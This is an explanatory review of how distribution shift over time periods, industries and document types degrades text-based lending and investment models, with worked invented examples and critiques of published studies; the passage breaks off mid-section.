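# Reliability of text-based lending and investment models across industries and time periods

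## How text becomes a financial decision, and what can shift

Text-based lending and investment models turn written or spoken language into a number that informs a loan or a trade. A bank may want the probability that a borrower will default, while a fund may want a forecast of tomorrow's return on a share. Researchers began by counting words in news stories and company reports. Many now use language models, which are neural networks that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text. With either method, analysts learn how text relates to financial outcomes from past data covering particular years, companies and industries. A model that worked well on that data may do worse on new text because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data analysts use to fit a model and the data they later apply it to.

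Lending and investment models use several kinds of text. Listed American companies file an annual report, the 10-K, in which managers discuss the year's results, and shorter 8-K filings after events such as a quarterly earnings release. On earnings calls, managers present the quarter and answer analysts' questions. News and social media posts add outsiders' views. A lender to small businesses often has none of these texts and relies on the borrower's description of the loan's purpose and the loan officer's notes. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews credit models that draw on all of these sources. Investors use much the same public texts, and *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, adds central bank statements.

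### From a note to a loan, from a headline to a trade

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses. A loan officer visits each business and writes an assessment of the borrower's general character, willingness to repay, and assets and debts. One note, about a borrower who later defaulted, mentions good relations with peers and full cooperation with the bank. It also records several late credit card payments, which the borrower explained by saying they had been busy.

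Software splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, converts them into a vector of 768 numbers that represents the whole note. The researchers join this vector to 18 ordinary credit variables and pass everything through a small neural network, which outputs a probability of default. They train the network on past loans with known outcomes, where y = 1 if the borrower fell 90 days behind and y = 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], where ŷ is the predicted probability. This formula penalizes confident wrong predictions much more than hesitant ones.

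To turn a predicted probability of default into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the bank refuses the loan or sends it to an underwriter for review. If a default costs the bank nineteen times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a default probability of 5%, so it matters a lot whether about 5% of the loans given that probability actually default.

Investors' pipelines start out similar but end differently. He (2026), in *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, feeds news headlines to two pretrained models, RoBERTa (a descendant of BERT) and Meta's Llama-2, and averages their internal vectors over the tokens of each headline. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, then forecasts the share's return from one market opening to the next. For 2020 forecasts, for example, the regression is fitted to headlines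 and returns from 2012 to 2017, and the size of the penalty is chosen using data from 2018 and 2019. The coefficients stay fixed throughout 2020, so even a careful design applies a link between words and returns that is some years old.

When a company has several headlines in a day, He averages the forecasts. A common next step is to rank all shares by forecast, buy those at the top and sell short those at the bottom (borrow and sell them, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Working systems add more steps between forecast and trade. Fu mentions filters that drop low-confidence signals, software that matches each text to the right share, and limits on exposure and turnover. This kind of strategy depends on the order of the forecasts, so the fund makes the same trades even if every forecast is too high by the same amount. But if a bank lends by a fixed threshold, forecasts that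 are all too high or too low lead it to refuse good borrowers or accept bad ones.

### Word lists, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Many pipelines contain an intermediate score, usually for sentiment, meaning whether the text is good or bad news. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) sorts the tools for scoring sentiment into three generations.

The oldest method of scoring text is the word list. The Loughran–McDonald dictionary marks words as positive or negative, and a text's score depends on how many of each it contains. It was made for corporate filings, since lists made for everyday English misclassify many financial terms. Counting words ignores how they fit together. *Large language models in finance* (Kirtac and Germano, 2025) gives the example of the headline "Apple reports record revenue despite concerns over supply chain disruptions",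 which a word list might score as negative because of "concerns" and "disruptions".

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained model, such as BERT or its financial version FinBERT, that developers train further on labelled examples of one task. It relates each word to the words on both sides of it, so it can account for how "despite" affects the meaning of a sentence. In Kirtac and Germano's example, the last layer reduces the 768 numbers representing the text to three raw scores: 2.5 for positive, 1.2 for neutral and −0.5 for negative. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of about 0.76, 0.21 and 0.04. The 0.76 is the model's confidence in the label "positive", but trading rules often treat it as a measure of how good the news is, which it is not.

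A large language model (LLM) such as GPT or Llama generates text one token at a time, and analysts can use it by writing a prompt, without training it further. In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 with one positive and one negative post from StockTwits, a social network for investors, followed by a new post with a blank label for the model to fill in.

The word list, the classifier and the LLM all seem to be tied to a period, even though only the classifier needs labelled examples. The word list reflects the filings its makers read, and the LLM reflects its pretraining text and any examples in the prompt. For all three, someone also used past outcomes to decide what score should trigger a trade or a refusal, and that rule can go out of date even if the language model works exactly as before.

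### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be a text and y the outcome that follows it. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each combination of text and outcome occurs in the data used to fit the model, and q(x, y) gives the same for the data the model is later applied to. Distribution shift means that q differs from p. For financial text, Guo and colleagues assume that the distribution differs from each period to the next.

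To see what kind of difference it is, split the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the main kinds of shift by which of four distributions stay the same: the mix of texts, p(x); the chance of each outcome given the text, p(y | x); the overall share of each outcome, p(y); and the mix of texts for a given outcome, such as default, p(x | y).

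For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 company files, and 100 of them contain the sentence "The company has drawn its credit line in full." Within a year, 20 of those 100 companies default, as do 20 of the other 900. A model fitted to these files learns to predict a 20% chance of default when a file contains the sentence and a 2.2% chance when it does not.

**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y | x). For example, the bank starts lending to builders, who use their credit lines heavily, so 300 files in 1,000 now contain the sentence. Of those companies, 20% still default. Total defaults rise, but the model's probabilities remain correct. In practice, the model often performs worse anyway, because the new mix includes kinds of text that were too rare in the old files for it to learn much about them.

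**Label shift** changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) alone. Suppose a recession triples defaults from 40 to 120. Half of the failing companies' files still contain the sentence, as do one in twelve of the healthy companies' files, but the default rate among files with the sentence is now 45%. As González and colleagues point out, p(y | x) changes simply because more companies default, even though failing and healthy companies each write as they did before. Every company's odds of default rise by the same factor, here about 3.3, so the model still ranks companies in the right order, but its probabilities are all far too low.

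**Concept shift** is a change in what the text signals. For example, banks might stop granting credit lines to weak companies, while strong companies begin to draw theirs in full as a precaution. The sentence might still appear in 100 files, but only 2 of those companies would default, compared with 38 of the other 900. The model would still treat the sentence as a warning, even though it is now a mildly good sign.

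| Invented case, 1,000 files | Files with the sentence | Default rate among these | Default rate among the rest | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period used for fitting | 100 | 20% | 2.2% | 40 |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 20% | 2.2% | 76 |
| Label shift | 133 | 45% | 6.9% | 120 |
| Concept shift | 100 | 2% | 4.2% | 40 |

Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and many authors write "drift" for "shift". Definitions of concept shift usually hold p(x) fixed, as the example does. González and colleagues argue that if all four distributions changed at once, nothing learnt from the old data would carry over. In practice, however, several things can change together. A recession changes who applies for loans, how many of them fail and what a drawn credit line means, all in the same months.

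Suppose a bank has 1,000 new files but not yet their outcomes, and it finds the sentence in 133 of them. It should expect about 46 defaults if this is covariate shift, or 120 if it is label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two, so the bank also needs to know why the files changed. Pure concept shift is even harder to detect because the texts look the same as before, and a lender may wait many months for the defaults that would reveal it.

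### Language labels and outcome labels

So far y has been an outcome label, recording whether a loan defaulted. Much of the research on financial text instead uses language labels, which record a judgement about the text. The Financial PhraseBank, a widely used test set, consists of sentences from financial news that annotators with financial training marked as positive, neutral or negative. Bisharat and Hean distinguish two kinds of validity that this practice can blur. "Linguistic validity" is agreement with such annotators, and "economic validity" is a relation to something that happened, in their case earnings surprises and next-day returns.

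Models that predict an annotator's label can be expected to hold up differently over time from models that predict a hidden state behind the text, because the direction of causation differs. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases where the text came first from cases where the label did. When an annotator reads a sentence and then labels it, the text causes the label. The same person should judge sentences from another industry in roughly the same way, so a change in the texts mostly affects p(x) and not p(y | x), which is called covariate shift. When a hidden state produces the text, as an illness produces symptoms, p(x) and p(y | x) can change together.

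Defaults and returns fit neither pattern cleanly. A company's condition shapes both what its managers write and whether it repays, but interest rates, customers and other lenders' willingness to wait also affect repayment long after the filing date. Share prices react to how the news differs from what investors already expected, and those expectations are mostly not in the text. An annotator would probably call the credit-line sentence negative in any year, but whether a default follows depends on the economy.

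Language labels are only fairly stable. Annotators may follow different conventions, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats as a source of concept shift. Some guidelines also ask for economic judgement. In *Tracking Turbulence Through Financial News During COVID-19* (2021), annotators marked an article as positive if they expected the news to raise a price. The labels that Guo and colleagues took from StockTwits, where users tag their own posts as bullish or bearish, also record a belief about the market. Outcome labels can change when the definition of the outcome changes. If a bank begins to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days overdue instead of 90, some files' labels change from 0 to 1 even though their contents are the same, which is concept shift by definition.

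Researchers disagree about which labels to train on. *FinMarBa* (2025) takes its labels from market reactions, on the grounds that human annotation does not accurately reflect the likely effect of news on prices. *EFSA* (2024) prefers labels from financial experts, because price movements contain noise from other sources. Both objections seem right, and they concern different goals. A fund that trades on a sentiment score depends on two relationships, one between text and sentiment and one between sentiment and returns. Evidence that the first is stable provides almost no information about the second.

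### What the usual scores measure

Accuracy is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. In the Chinese loan data, 2,400 borrowers repaid and 60 defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 97.6% of the time. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged cases that are right, and recall (R), the share of true cases that the model finds. It equals 2PR/(P + R) and runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 in many papers. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Mean squared error, common for return forecasts, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the borrowers given a 20% chance of default should default.

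These measures can move in different directions after the same event. Suppose the invented bank flags every file that contains the sentence. In the recession, AUROC stays at 0.71 because it depends only on p(x | y), which label shift doesn't change. F1 rises from 0.29 to 0.47 because more companies default, so more of the flags are correct. Calibration gets much worse, with 45% of companies defaulting where the model predicts 20%. A fund that only ranks companies might reasonably keep using the model, but a bank that prices loans from those probabilities would lose money, even though AUROC held steady and F1 improved. Under concept shift, AUROC also falls, to 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance.

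## Why a model fitted to one period does worse in the next

A model can do worse on text from a new period for four reasons: new topics and words appear, the balance of good and bad news changes, familiar words take on new meanings, and words that went with a label only by coincidence stop doing so. Fine-tuned classifiers of investors' posts have lost roughly 1 to 5.5 F1 points after a single month. The evidence on longer gaps is more mixed. Much of it suggests that the language model itself goes out of date slowly, but it is less clear how quickly the rule built on top of it does.

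### New topics and words

In December 2019 no news story contained the word "COVID-19", so a classifier fitted to that year's news had no examples linking the word to gains or losses. It could still split the word into shorter tokens, but it had learned the vectors for those tokens from other contexts.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of small point-in-time language models, each trained only on text available before a stated date. The series has one model for each year-end from 1999 to 2024. The researchers gave the 2018 and 2019 models the start of a sentence about the global economy in 2020 that should have ended with "COVID" or "coronavirus". The 2019 model produced "H1N", the start of the swine flu virus's name, and the 2018 model produced "Asian flu".

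To measure the effect of age more generally, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year of web text and tested every model on every year. Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t, where a higher loss means worse predictions of the next token. Some years' text is harder to predict for any model, so they subtract the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

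ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This excess loss grew smoothly as the two years moved further apart, in all three web collections. It was also larger when an older model was applied to newer text than when a newer model was applied to older text. Banks and funds are always in the first situation, since they can only fit models to the past.

Some of this change came from how the web pages were collected, rather than from how people write. In 2017 the organisation collecting the pages widened its coverage, and the number of websites in one collection doubled. A fund could cause the same kind of jump by adding a new supplier to its news feed, even if the economy hadn't changed.

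A model can have a higher loss on new text without forecasting defaults or returns any worse. New vocabulary may be only covariate shift, and much of it may be irrelevant to the outcome. The invented bank's sentence about a fully drawn credit line would read the same in 2019 and 2024. New words matter most when they name the new development itself, as "COVID-19" did in early 2020.

Newer language models can also do worse in later periods. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FreshBench, on which newer models were more capable overall, but their performance often declined faster on questions about the time after their release.

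### A different balance of good and bad news

Most posts on StockTwits are bullish, but Guo and colleagues found that the size of the majority moves with prices from month to month. Among posts mentioning Apple, the monthly proportion that were bullish had a rank correlation of 0.397 with Apple's monthly stock return. For Tesla, the correlation was 0.459.

A classifier absorbs the usual balance during training. Bayes' rule shows how this affects its output:

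log [p(bullish | x) / p(bearish | x)] = log [p(x | bullish) / p(x | bearish)] + log [p(bullish) / p(bearish)]

The left side is the log odds that post x is bullish. On the right, one term measures the evidence in the post and the other measures the overall balance of bullish and bearish posts. Suppose that 80% of posts are bullish in the training month and 60% in the next, and that bullish and bearish investors each write as they did before. The overall odds that a post is bullish fall from 4 to 1.5. Strongly worded posts keep their labels, but a vague post that the old model rates 70% likely to be bullish should now get 47%, so the model labels it bullish when bearish is the better guess.

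This is label shift, and it causes the model to mislabel more vague bearish posts as bullish just as the market turns down. The ranking of posts still holds, as it did for the invented bank's companies, but a fund that counts bullish and bearish labels would overestimate how bullish the posts are.

### Words that change their meaning

Some words change their meaning within weeks. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives "corona" and "vaccine" in 2020 as examples. It cites Ishihara and colleagues, who found that language models' performance fell suddenly when meanings were unstable. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* adds "meme stocks" and "supply-chain disruptions", which carry associations from particular years.

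Slower changes are harder to notice. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, followed the words of the Loughran–McDonald dictionary through annual reports and financial news from 1997 to 2018, and through managers' answers on earnings calls from 2003 to 2018. For each year and each type of text, they trained a separate word2vec model. This is a small neural network that gives every word a vector based on its neighbours, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They then averaged the vectors of the dictionary's positive words and those of its negative words, which gave two centres, and scored each word by

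intensity = cos(v, centre of its own group) − cos(v, centre of the opposite group)

where v is the word's vector and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A negative word such as "loss" scores high if it appears in the same contexts as other negative words, and low if its contexts resemble those of positive words.

In annual reports, negative words became less negative over the years relative to the same words in calls and in news. Positive words showed no such difference. Between 1997 and 2018, the share of negative words in the annual reports rose by 85%, and the share of sentences that mix negative and positive words rose by 103%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers surround bad news with good news, and that fear of lawsuits leads them to mention more risks. In either case, a program that counts negative words would report worsening news from companies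 whose business had not changed.

The researchers also tested whether the word list was still associated with share returns. In reports from before 2008, a higher share of negative words was associated with lower returns in the days after filing. Over the full period to 2018, the association was no longer statistically significant. When they kept only the third of the negative words with the highest intensity in each year, the association was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The evidence was stronger in the section where managers discuss the year's results, but the association was still small: a typical increase in these strong words was associated with a 0.16% lower return over four days.

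The full, older word list still predicted lower earnings in the following year. Its link to returns may also have weakened because investors began to react to reports differently. However, the high-intensity words had a better record, which suggests that changes in meaning played some part. Classifiers such as BERT may be less affected than word lists, but they too learn what a mixed sentence implies from examples of a particular period.

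### Words that matched the label by coincidence

Suppose Tesla's shares rise for six months, so that nearly every post containing "Tesla" has a bullish label. Giving "Tesla" a positive weight then reduces a model's errors in training. If the shares later fall, investors still use the name with the same meaning, but its positive weight still pushes the model's predictions towards bullish. A human annotator would not treat the name as an opinion, but in the training data it predicted bullish labels, as words like "bullish" did.

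Guo and colleagues looked for such words with logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word one coefficient. They listed the thirty words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative. Some are obviously connected with an investor's view, such as "bulls", "bears", "shorts", "dump" and "squeeze". Others are "caterpillar", "kellogg", "owens", "devices", "pharmaceuticals" and "paper", along with fragments such as "incbr". The researchers judged that most of the thirty were not directly connected with sentiment.

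The list shows that the problem exists, but not how serious it is. A rare word can get a large coefficient because the few posts containing it happened to share a label, but the word will then affect very few new posts. BERT combines words in more complicated ways, so it may depend on different coincidences or on fewer of them.

### The loss after one month

Guo and colleagues (2023) seem to have run the first systematic test of how much performance financial sentiment models lose over time. They collected 418,893 StockTwits posts from 2014 to 2016 and divided them into 36 months. In each month they held out 15% of the posts for testing and fitted models to the rest. They tested each month's models on that month's held-out posts and on the next month's. The table gives average F1 scores over the 35 pairs of consecutive months.

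| Model | Both labels, same month | Both labels, next month | Bearish posts, same month | Bearish posts, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 75.8 | 65.1 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 77.9 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| FinBERT | 76.7 | 73.3 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 66.4 | 67.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |

The researchers got these results for the three fine-tuned classifiers by updating the previous month's model with the new month's posts. Other ways of using past data made the drop smaller or larger, but none removed it.

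Nearly all of the loss was on bearish posts; BERT's score on bullish posts fell only from 93.1 to 92.1. Because bearish posts were rarer, the researchers duplicated them until both labels were equally common and repeated the test, but the drop remained. FinBERT, which had extra training on financial text, lost about as much as BERT and scored lower in both months.

The design controls well for some months being harder than others. Every month except the first and last serves as both a "same month" and a "next month", so a difficult month lowers both averages. The design controls less well for near-duplicate posts. The researchers split each month's posts at random, so a model could train on one post about a company's announcement and then be tested on a near-copy from the same month. Part of the 3.3-point drop for BERT may therefore come from an inflated score in the same-month test. But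 someone using the model would always be applying it to new posts, so 75.8 is the relevant score.

To connect the loss with changes in the data, Guo and colleagues measured how far the labels attached to each word moved from month t to month t + 1:

D = Σᵥ pₜ(v) · KL( pₜ(y | v) ‖ pₜ₊₁(y | v) )

Here pₜ(v) is how often word v appears in month t, and pₜ(y | v) gives the shares of bullish and bearish labels among posts that contain it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For example, if 80% of posts with "Tesla" are bullish in one month and 50% in the next, the word's divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the bullish share of posts with the word "bullish" falls from 97% to 96%, the divergence is only about 0.001. The sum gives common words more weight.

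Drops tended to be larger in months with a larger D. The rank correlation was 0.385 for BERT, 0.345 for RoBERTa and 0.281 for FinBERT, though the FinBERT result could be due to chance (p = 0.096). These correlations are weak, and they don't show which of the four causes was responsible. When the whole market turns bearish, the labels attached to almost every word change, so D rises under label shift as well as when particular words lose their value. The formula also ignores new words, because a word that doesn't appear in month t has pₜ(v) = 0.

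The researchers also prompted GPT-3.5 with examples from month t, and its score did not drop, though it was well below BERT's even in BERT's worse month. They note that GPT-3.5's training data covered the years of the test, so neither month was really new to it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a large language model copes with text from after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

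The study also covers only one-month gaps, on one social network, in years without a US recession. It does not estimate how much money a fund would lose from the extra errors.

### What happened during COVID

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied more turbulent times in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*. They used news about 110 large American companies to forecast the next day's share return in four periods: November and December 2019, 1 January to 23 March 2020, May and June 2020, and mid-February to mid-June 2022, when interest rates were rising. They compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which they trained on weighted word counts. The table gives mean squared errors.

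| Period | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Before COVID | 2.80 | 3.08 |
| COVID | 40.95 | 3.74 |
| After the first COVID shock | 4.44 | 3.48 |
| Rising interest rates | 5.09 | 6.47 |

Sun and colleagues trained and tested a new model within each period, using the first 60% of the articles for training and the last 20% for testing. The jump from 2.80 to 40.95 therefore doesn't show how a model trained on 2019 data performs in 2020. If the news was spread evenly, the COVID model was trained mainly on articles from January and February 2020 and tested on the March crash. This is still a test on later data, but the gap is only weeks and the model had very little training data.

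Squared error also rises in a volatile market, even if a model extracts as much information from the news as before. A forecast of zero return every day would have a mean squared error equal to the average squared return. If typical daily moves rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, that error would rise from about 2.8 to about 41, which is almost exactly the change reported for DistilBERT. Sun and colleagues compare their models with each other, but not with a forecast of zero.

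But volatility can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM's error barely rose. If forecasting zero every day would have given an error of about 41 in the same test, the LSTM explained roughly 90% of the variation in next-day returns, which is not believable. If returns were calm enough for the LSTM's error of 3.74 to be ordinary, DistilBERT made enormous mistakes, perhaps because training on a few weeks of news was unstable. The two models' errors may also not be comparable for some other reason. I would not use DistilBERT's error of 40.95 to estimate how a crisis affects a text model.

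The paper's measure of changing vocabulary has problems too. Sun and colleagues compare word frequencies between periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and link larger differences to larger errors. They report the divergence between the periods before and during COVID as 0.20 in one passage and 0.24 in another, and the divergence between COVID and the period of rising rates as both 0.24 and 0.27. No model was trained on one period and tested on another, so these differences in vocabulary can't have caused the errors in the table.

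The researchers compared articles about one kind of event, earnings announcements, to test whether the news changed because different things happened or because journalists described similar things differently. They converted the articles into vectors and measured the average distance between them. Within a period, the distance was 0.92 before COVID and 0.87 during it. Between periods, it was about twice as large, at 1.82 between pre-COVID and COVID articles and 1.74 between articles from mid-2020 and those from the period of rising rates. The models' forecasts also became more sensitive to small changes in wording, such as replacing "growth" with "decline".

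Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the language itself had changed, but articles matched by type of event can still describe very different news. An earnings announcement in March 2020 might report closed shops and withdrawn forecasts, while one in November 2019 might report a good quarter. A stricter control would compare the wording only between companies with similar results, earnings surprises and outlooks.

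*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy instead of squared error, which avoids the problem of volatile returns. Sentiment models lost up to 23.4% of their accuracy on social media posts about COVID when uncertainty peaked, and up to 15.6% on posts about an election while votes were being counted. These figures describe the worst moments, and the posts were not about finance. Still, the results suggest that a model can briefly do much worse than its yearly average.

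### Longer gaps and signs of stability

Some studies find little or no loss of performance. *Temporal Sentiment Shift Detection in Financial Markets*, a master's thesis (Guduguntla, 2025), tested FinBERT on news about eight technology companies from 2009 to 2023. The model's F1 score was between 0.913 and 0.920 in all five types of market, including bull markets, bear markets and periods of high volatility. Within a week of a change from one type to another, accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 91.5% overall.

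Guduguntla's steady scores are weak evidence that a model will still perform well in a new period, because the training and test data both included articles from every type of market. The labels also came from two existing sentiment models, one of them a version of FinBERT, so the test partly measures how well FinBERT reproduces the output of a related model. Because the labels describe the language of the articles, the scores are also little evidence that the model can predict returns.

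He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, provide much stronger evidence. They trained two series of point-in-time models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with one version per year from 1999 to 2024. They turned news headlines into vectors with each version, forecast the next day's returns with a ridge regression, and simulated buying the top tenth of shares and selling short the bottom tenth. The test ran from January 2008 to July 2023.

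Performance was similar across all the versions, including those whose training text ended in 1999. When the researchers switched to the latest available ChronoBERT each year, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 4.80. Even StoriesLM, a model trained on news articles up to 1963, reached 3.42. It was trained on far less text than ChronoBERT, so its lower score may have little to do with the age of that text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models. Portfolios based on point-in-time models did nearly as well as those based on models trained on text from all years.

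However, He and colleagues fitted a new regression every month and averaged its coefficients with those of all earlier months. Even if the language model was decades old, the link between its vectors and share returns was updated every month. A fund can reasonably infer that it need not replace its language model every year, but not that it can stop updating the regression.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* comes closer to testing a rule that nobody updates. Each version of ChronoGPT-Instruct classified headlines as favourable or unfavourable for the company's share price, and trades were based directly on its answers, with no regression in between. From 2007 to 2023, even the earliest versions did well. Switching to the latest version each year gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, slightly better than the average single version. The paper attributes the advantage to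 models' familiarity with the language of their own time.

This result has two limitations. All the versions learnt to follow instructions from the same examples, which contained only pre-2000 knowledge, and the researchers suspect that this made them more alike. The comparison also gives each version one score for the whole period, so a good average could hide several bad months. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model becomes useless for reading financial news within a few years. The task of judging whether a headline is good news changes fairly little over time, and much of the drop in performance in Guo and colleagues' test may come from what their classifiers learnt about particular companies and months.

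Current large language models can be more or less accurate on newer text. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on text from different years, accuracy fell over time on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about news. They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including FinQA, which asks for calculations from the earnings reports of large American companies between 1999 and 2019. Across these tests, older scores were worse predictors of a model's score in a later year, and the largest errors grew the most. A bank that relies on an accuracy figure from several years ago may therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's current accuracy, even if the model has not changed.

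## Why a model fitted to some companies and industries fails on others

A model may do worse on text from companies or industries it was not fitted to, even if that text dates from the same months as its training data. This can happen when a bank that has mostly lent to software companies starts lending to mining companies, or when a fund applies a model fitted to large companies to small ones. Words can mean different things in different industries, and different kinds of document can present the same facts differently. The model may also have learnt to recognise particular companies, which is little help with a company that was not in its training data. There is good evidence for all of this, but much less about how much accuracy a model loses in a new industry, because studies that compare industries often lack the necessary control.

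### Words that depend on the industry

Concept shift can occur between industries as well as between years. For the invented bank, the sentence "The company has drawn its credit line in full" was a warning. But a toy shop might do so every October to buy stock for Christmas, and repay the loan in January. If the bank's old files came mainly from manufacturers, its model would rate healthy toy shops as risky borrowers every autumn.

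The best-known evidence comes from word lists. Finance researchers used to score texts with the negative words of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general list from psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, counted these words in 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are typically not negative in finance made up 73.8% of the count, such as "tax", "cost", "board", "liability" and "vice", which often appears as part of "vice-president". The figure is a share of occurrences, not of entries on the list, so common words weigh heavily in it.

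These mistakes distort measures of tone in two ways. "Tax" and "board" appear in the vast majority of reports, whatever the industry, so counting them as negative adds noise and makes any real link between tone and returns look weaker. "Mine", "cancer", "crude" and "tire" are more likely to identify an industry than to report bad news, so a score that counts them partly measures what a company does. Loughran and McDonald warn that such words can produce false findings. For example, if oil shares did badly during the years of a study, "crude" would appear to predict low returns.

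Suppose a bank has lent to 500 mining companies and 500 software companies. During the period used to fit the model, 40 of the mining companies (8%) and 10 of the software companies (2%) default. The word "mine" appears in every mining company's file and in no software company's file. A model that uses only this word has an AUROC of 0.66 across all 1,000 borrowers, which looks like modest skill. Within either industry its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because every company gets the same score. If metal prices then rise and only 2% of mining companies default, the model will still predict 8%. If the bank starts lending to shipping companies, the model will give all of them a 2% chance of default because their files don't mention mines.

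To see the general problem, let k stand for the industry. The chance of an outcome given a text is then

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) p(y | x, k)

A model fitted to several industries at once estimates only the sum over k of p(k | x) p(y | x, k), where p(k | x) is the probability that text x comes from industry k, and p(y | x, k) is the probability of outcome y when a company in that industry writes x. A word such as "mine" can change the prediction solely by changing p(k | x), even if it doesn't help predict which mining companies will fail. A new industry adds a term to the sum, and the model was fitted without data from that industry.

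To replace the general list, Loughran and McDonald compiled the dictionary that now bears their name, with 2,337 negative words such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". When they sorted reports into five groups by the share of Harvard words, they found no pattern in share returns around the filing date. With their own list there was a strong one. They also tried giving each word in a report a weight:

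w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] · log(N / df)

In this formula, tf is the number of times the word appears in the report, a is the report's average word count, N is the number of reports and df is the number of reports containing the word. With these weights, the Harvard list generally did about as well as the new one, largely because the last factor is close to zero for a word that appears in nearly every report.

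However, the weights don't remove industry words. If "crude" appeared in one report in twenty, the last factor in its weight would be about 3. For "loss", which appears in more than 90% of reports, that factor is at most about 0.1. Weighting reduces the noise from common words but can give industry words more influence. Loughran and McDonald controlled separately for 48 industries in their regressions. A bank or fund that uses a raw tone score in its own model needs to add a similar control.

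Another response is to build a list for each industry. *Predicting Stock Prices* (Lees, 2023), an honours thesis, applied machine learning to 63,345 earnings calls to build lists of two-word phrases from managers' answers to analysts' questions, with one list for all companies and one for each of eleven sectors. The phrase "collect data" was positive in health care and negative in information technology. Lees suggests that collecting data promises better treatments in health care but raises privacy concerns in technology. The general list also lacked 36% of the phrases distinctive of information technology, including "early adopter" and "customer subscription".

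The explanation for "collect data" is plausible, but the phrase could also have changed sign by chance. Lees builds on a method that uses share price reactions to decide which phrases are positive, so a phrase's sign depends partly on which companies happened to use it and how their shares did. Splitting the calls into eleven sectors leaves fewer than 6,000 per sector on average, which makes chance sign changes more likely. The thesis reports that machine-learned lists beat the market benchmark by 8.52% a year, compared with 3.44% for lists made by people, but we can't tell how much of that difference comes from splitting the lists by industry.

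BERT and LLMs can use the surrounding words to tell a coal mine from the pronoun "mine", so they should make fewer of the Harvard list's mistakes. But a model that interprets the word correctly can still use it as a sign of the industry. Sun and colleagues, who compared four economic periods (see the previous section), also plotted the vectors of their news articles with t-SNE, a method that flattens long vectors into a two-dimensional map. The articles clustered more sharply by sector than by period, especially for information technology, health care and financial companies. The map is only visual evidence, and articles about drug companies can be expected to resemble each other. But if the vectors separate industries this clearly, a model that forecasts returns from them can easily learn which industries did well in the training years.

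### The same figures in a different kind of document

A model may also fail on familiar companies when it reads a different kind of document. *Effective Performance Measurement* (Aavang, Tjalk-Bøggild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that find performance figures and name them, for example by linking "$43.3 billion" to "revenue". Filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) follow standard templates and attach machine-readable tags to many figures, so they provide plenty of labelled training data. Earnings calls have no such tags.

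The researchers collected 2023 and 2024 earnings calls from 20 large American companies, including Apple, Boeing, ExxonMobil and JPMorgan Chase. They chose ten full transcripts at random, each from a different company. One expert marked the performance figures and their descriptions, and checked the work again three months later. This produced 934 groups, each linking a figure to the words that describe it.

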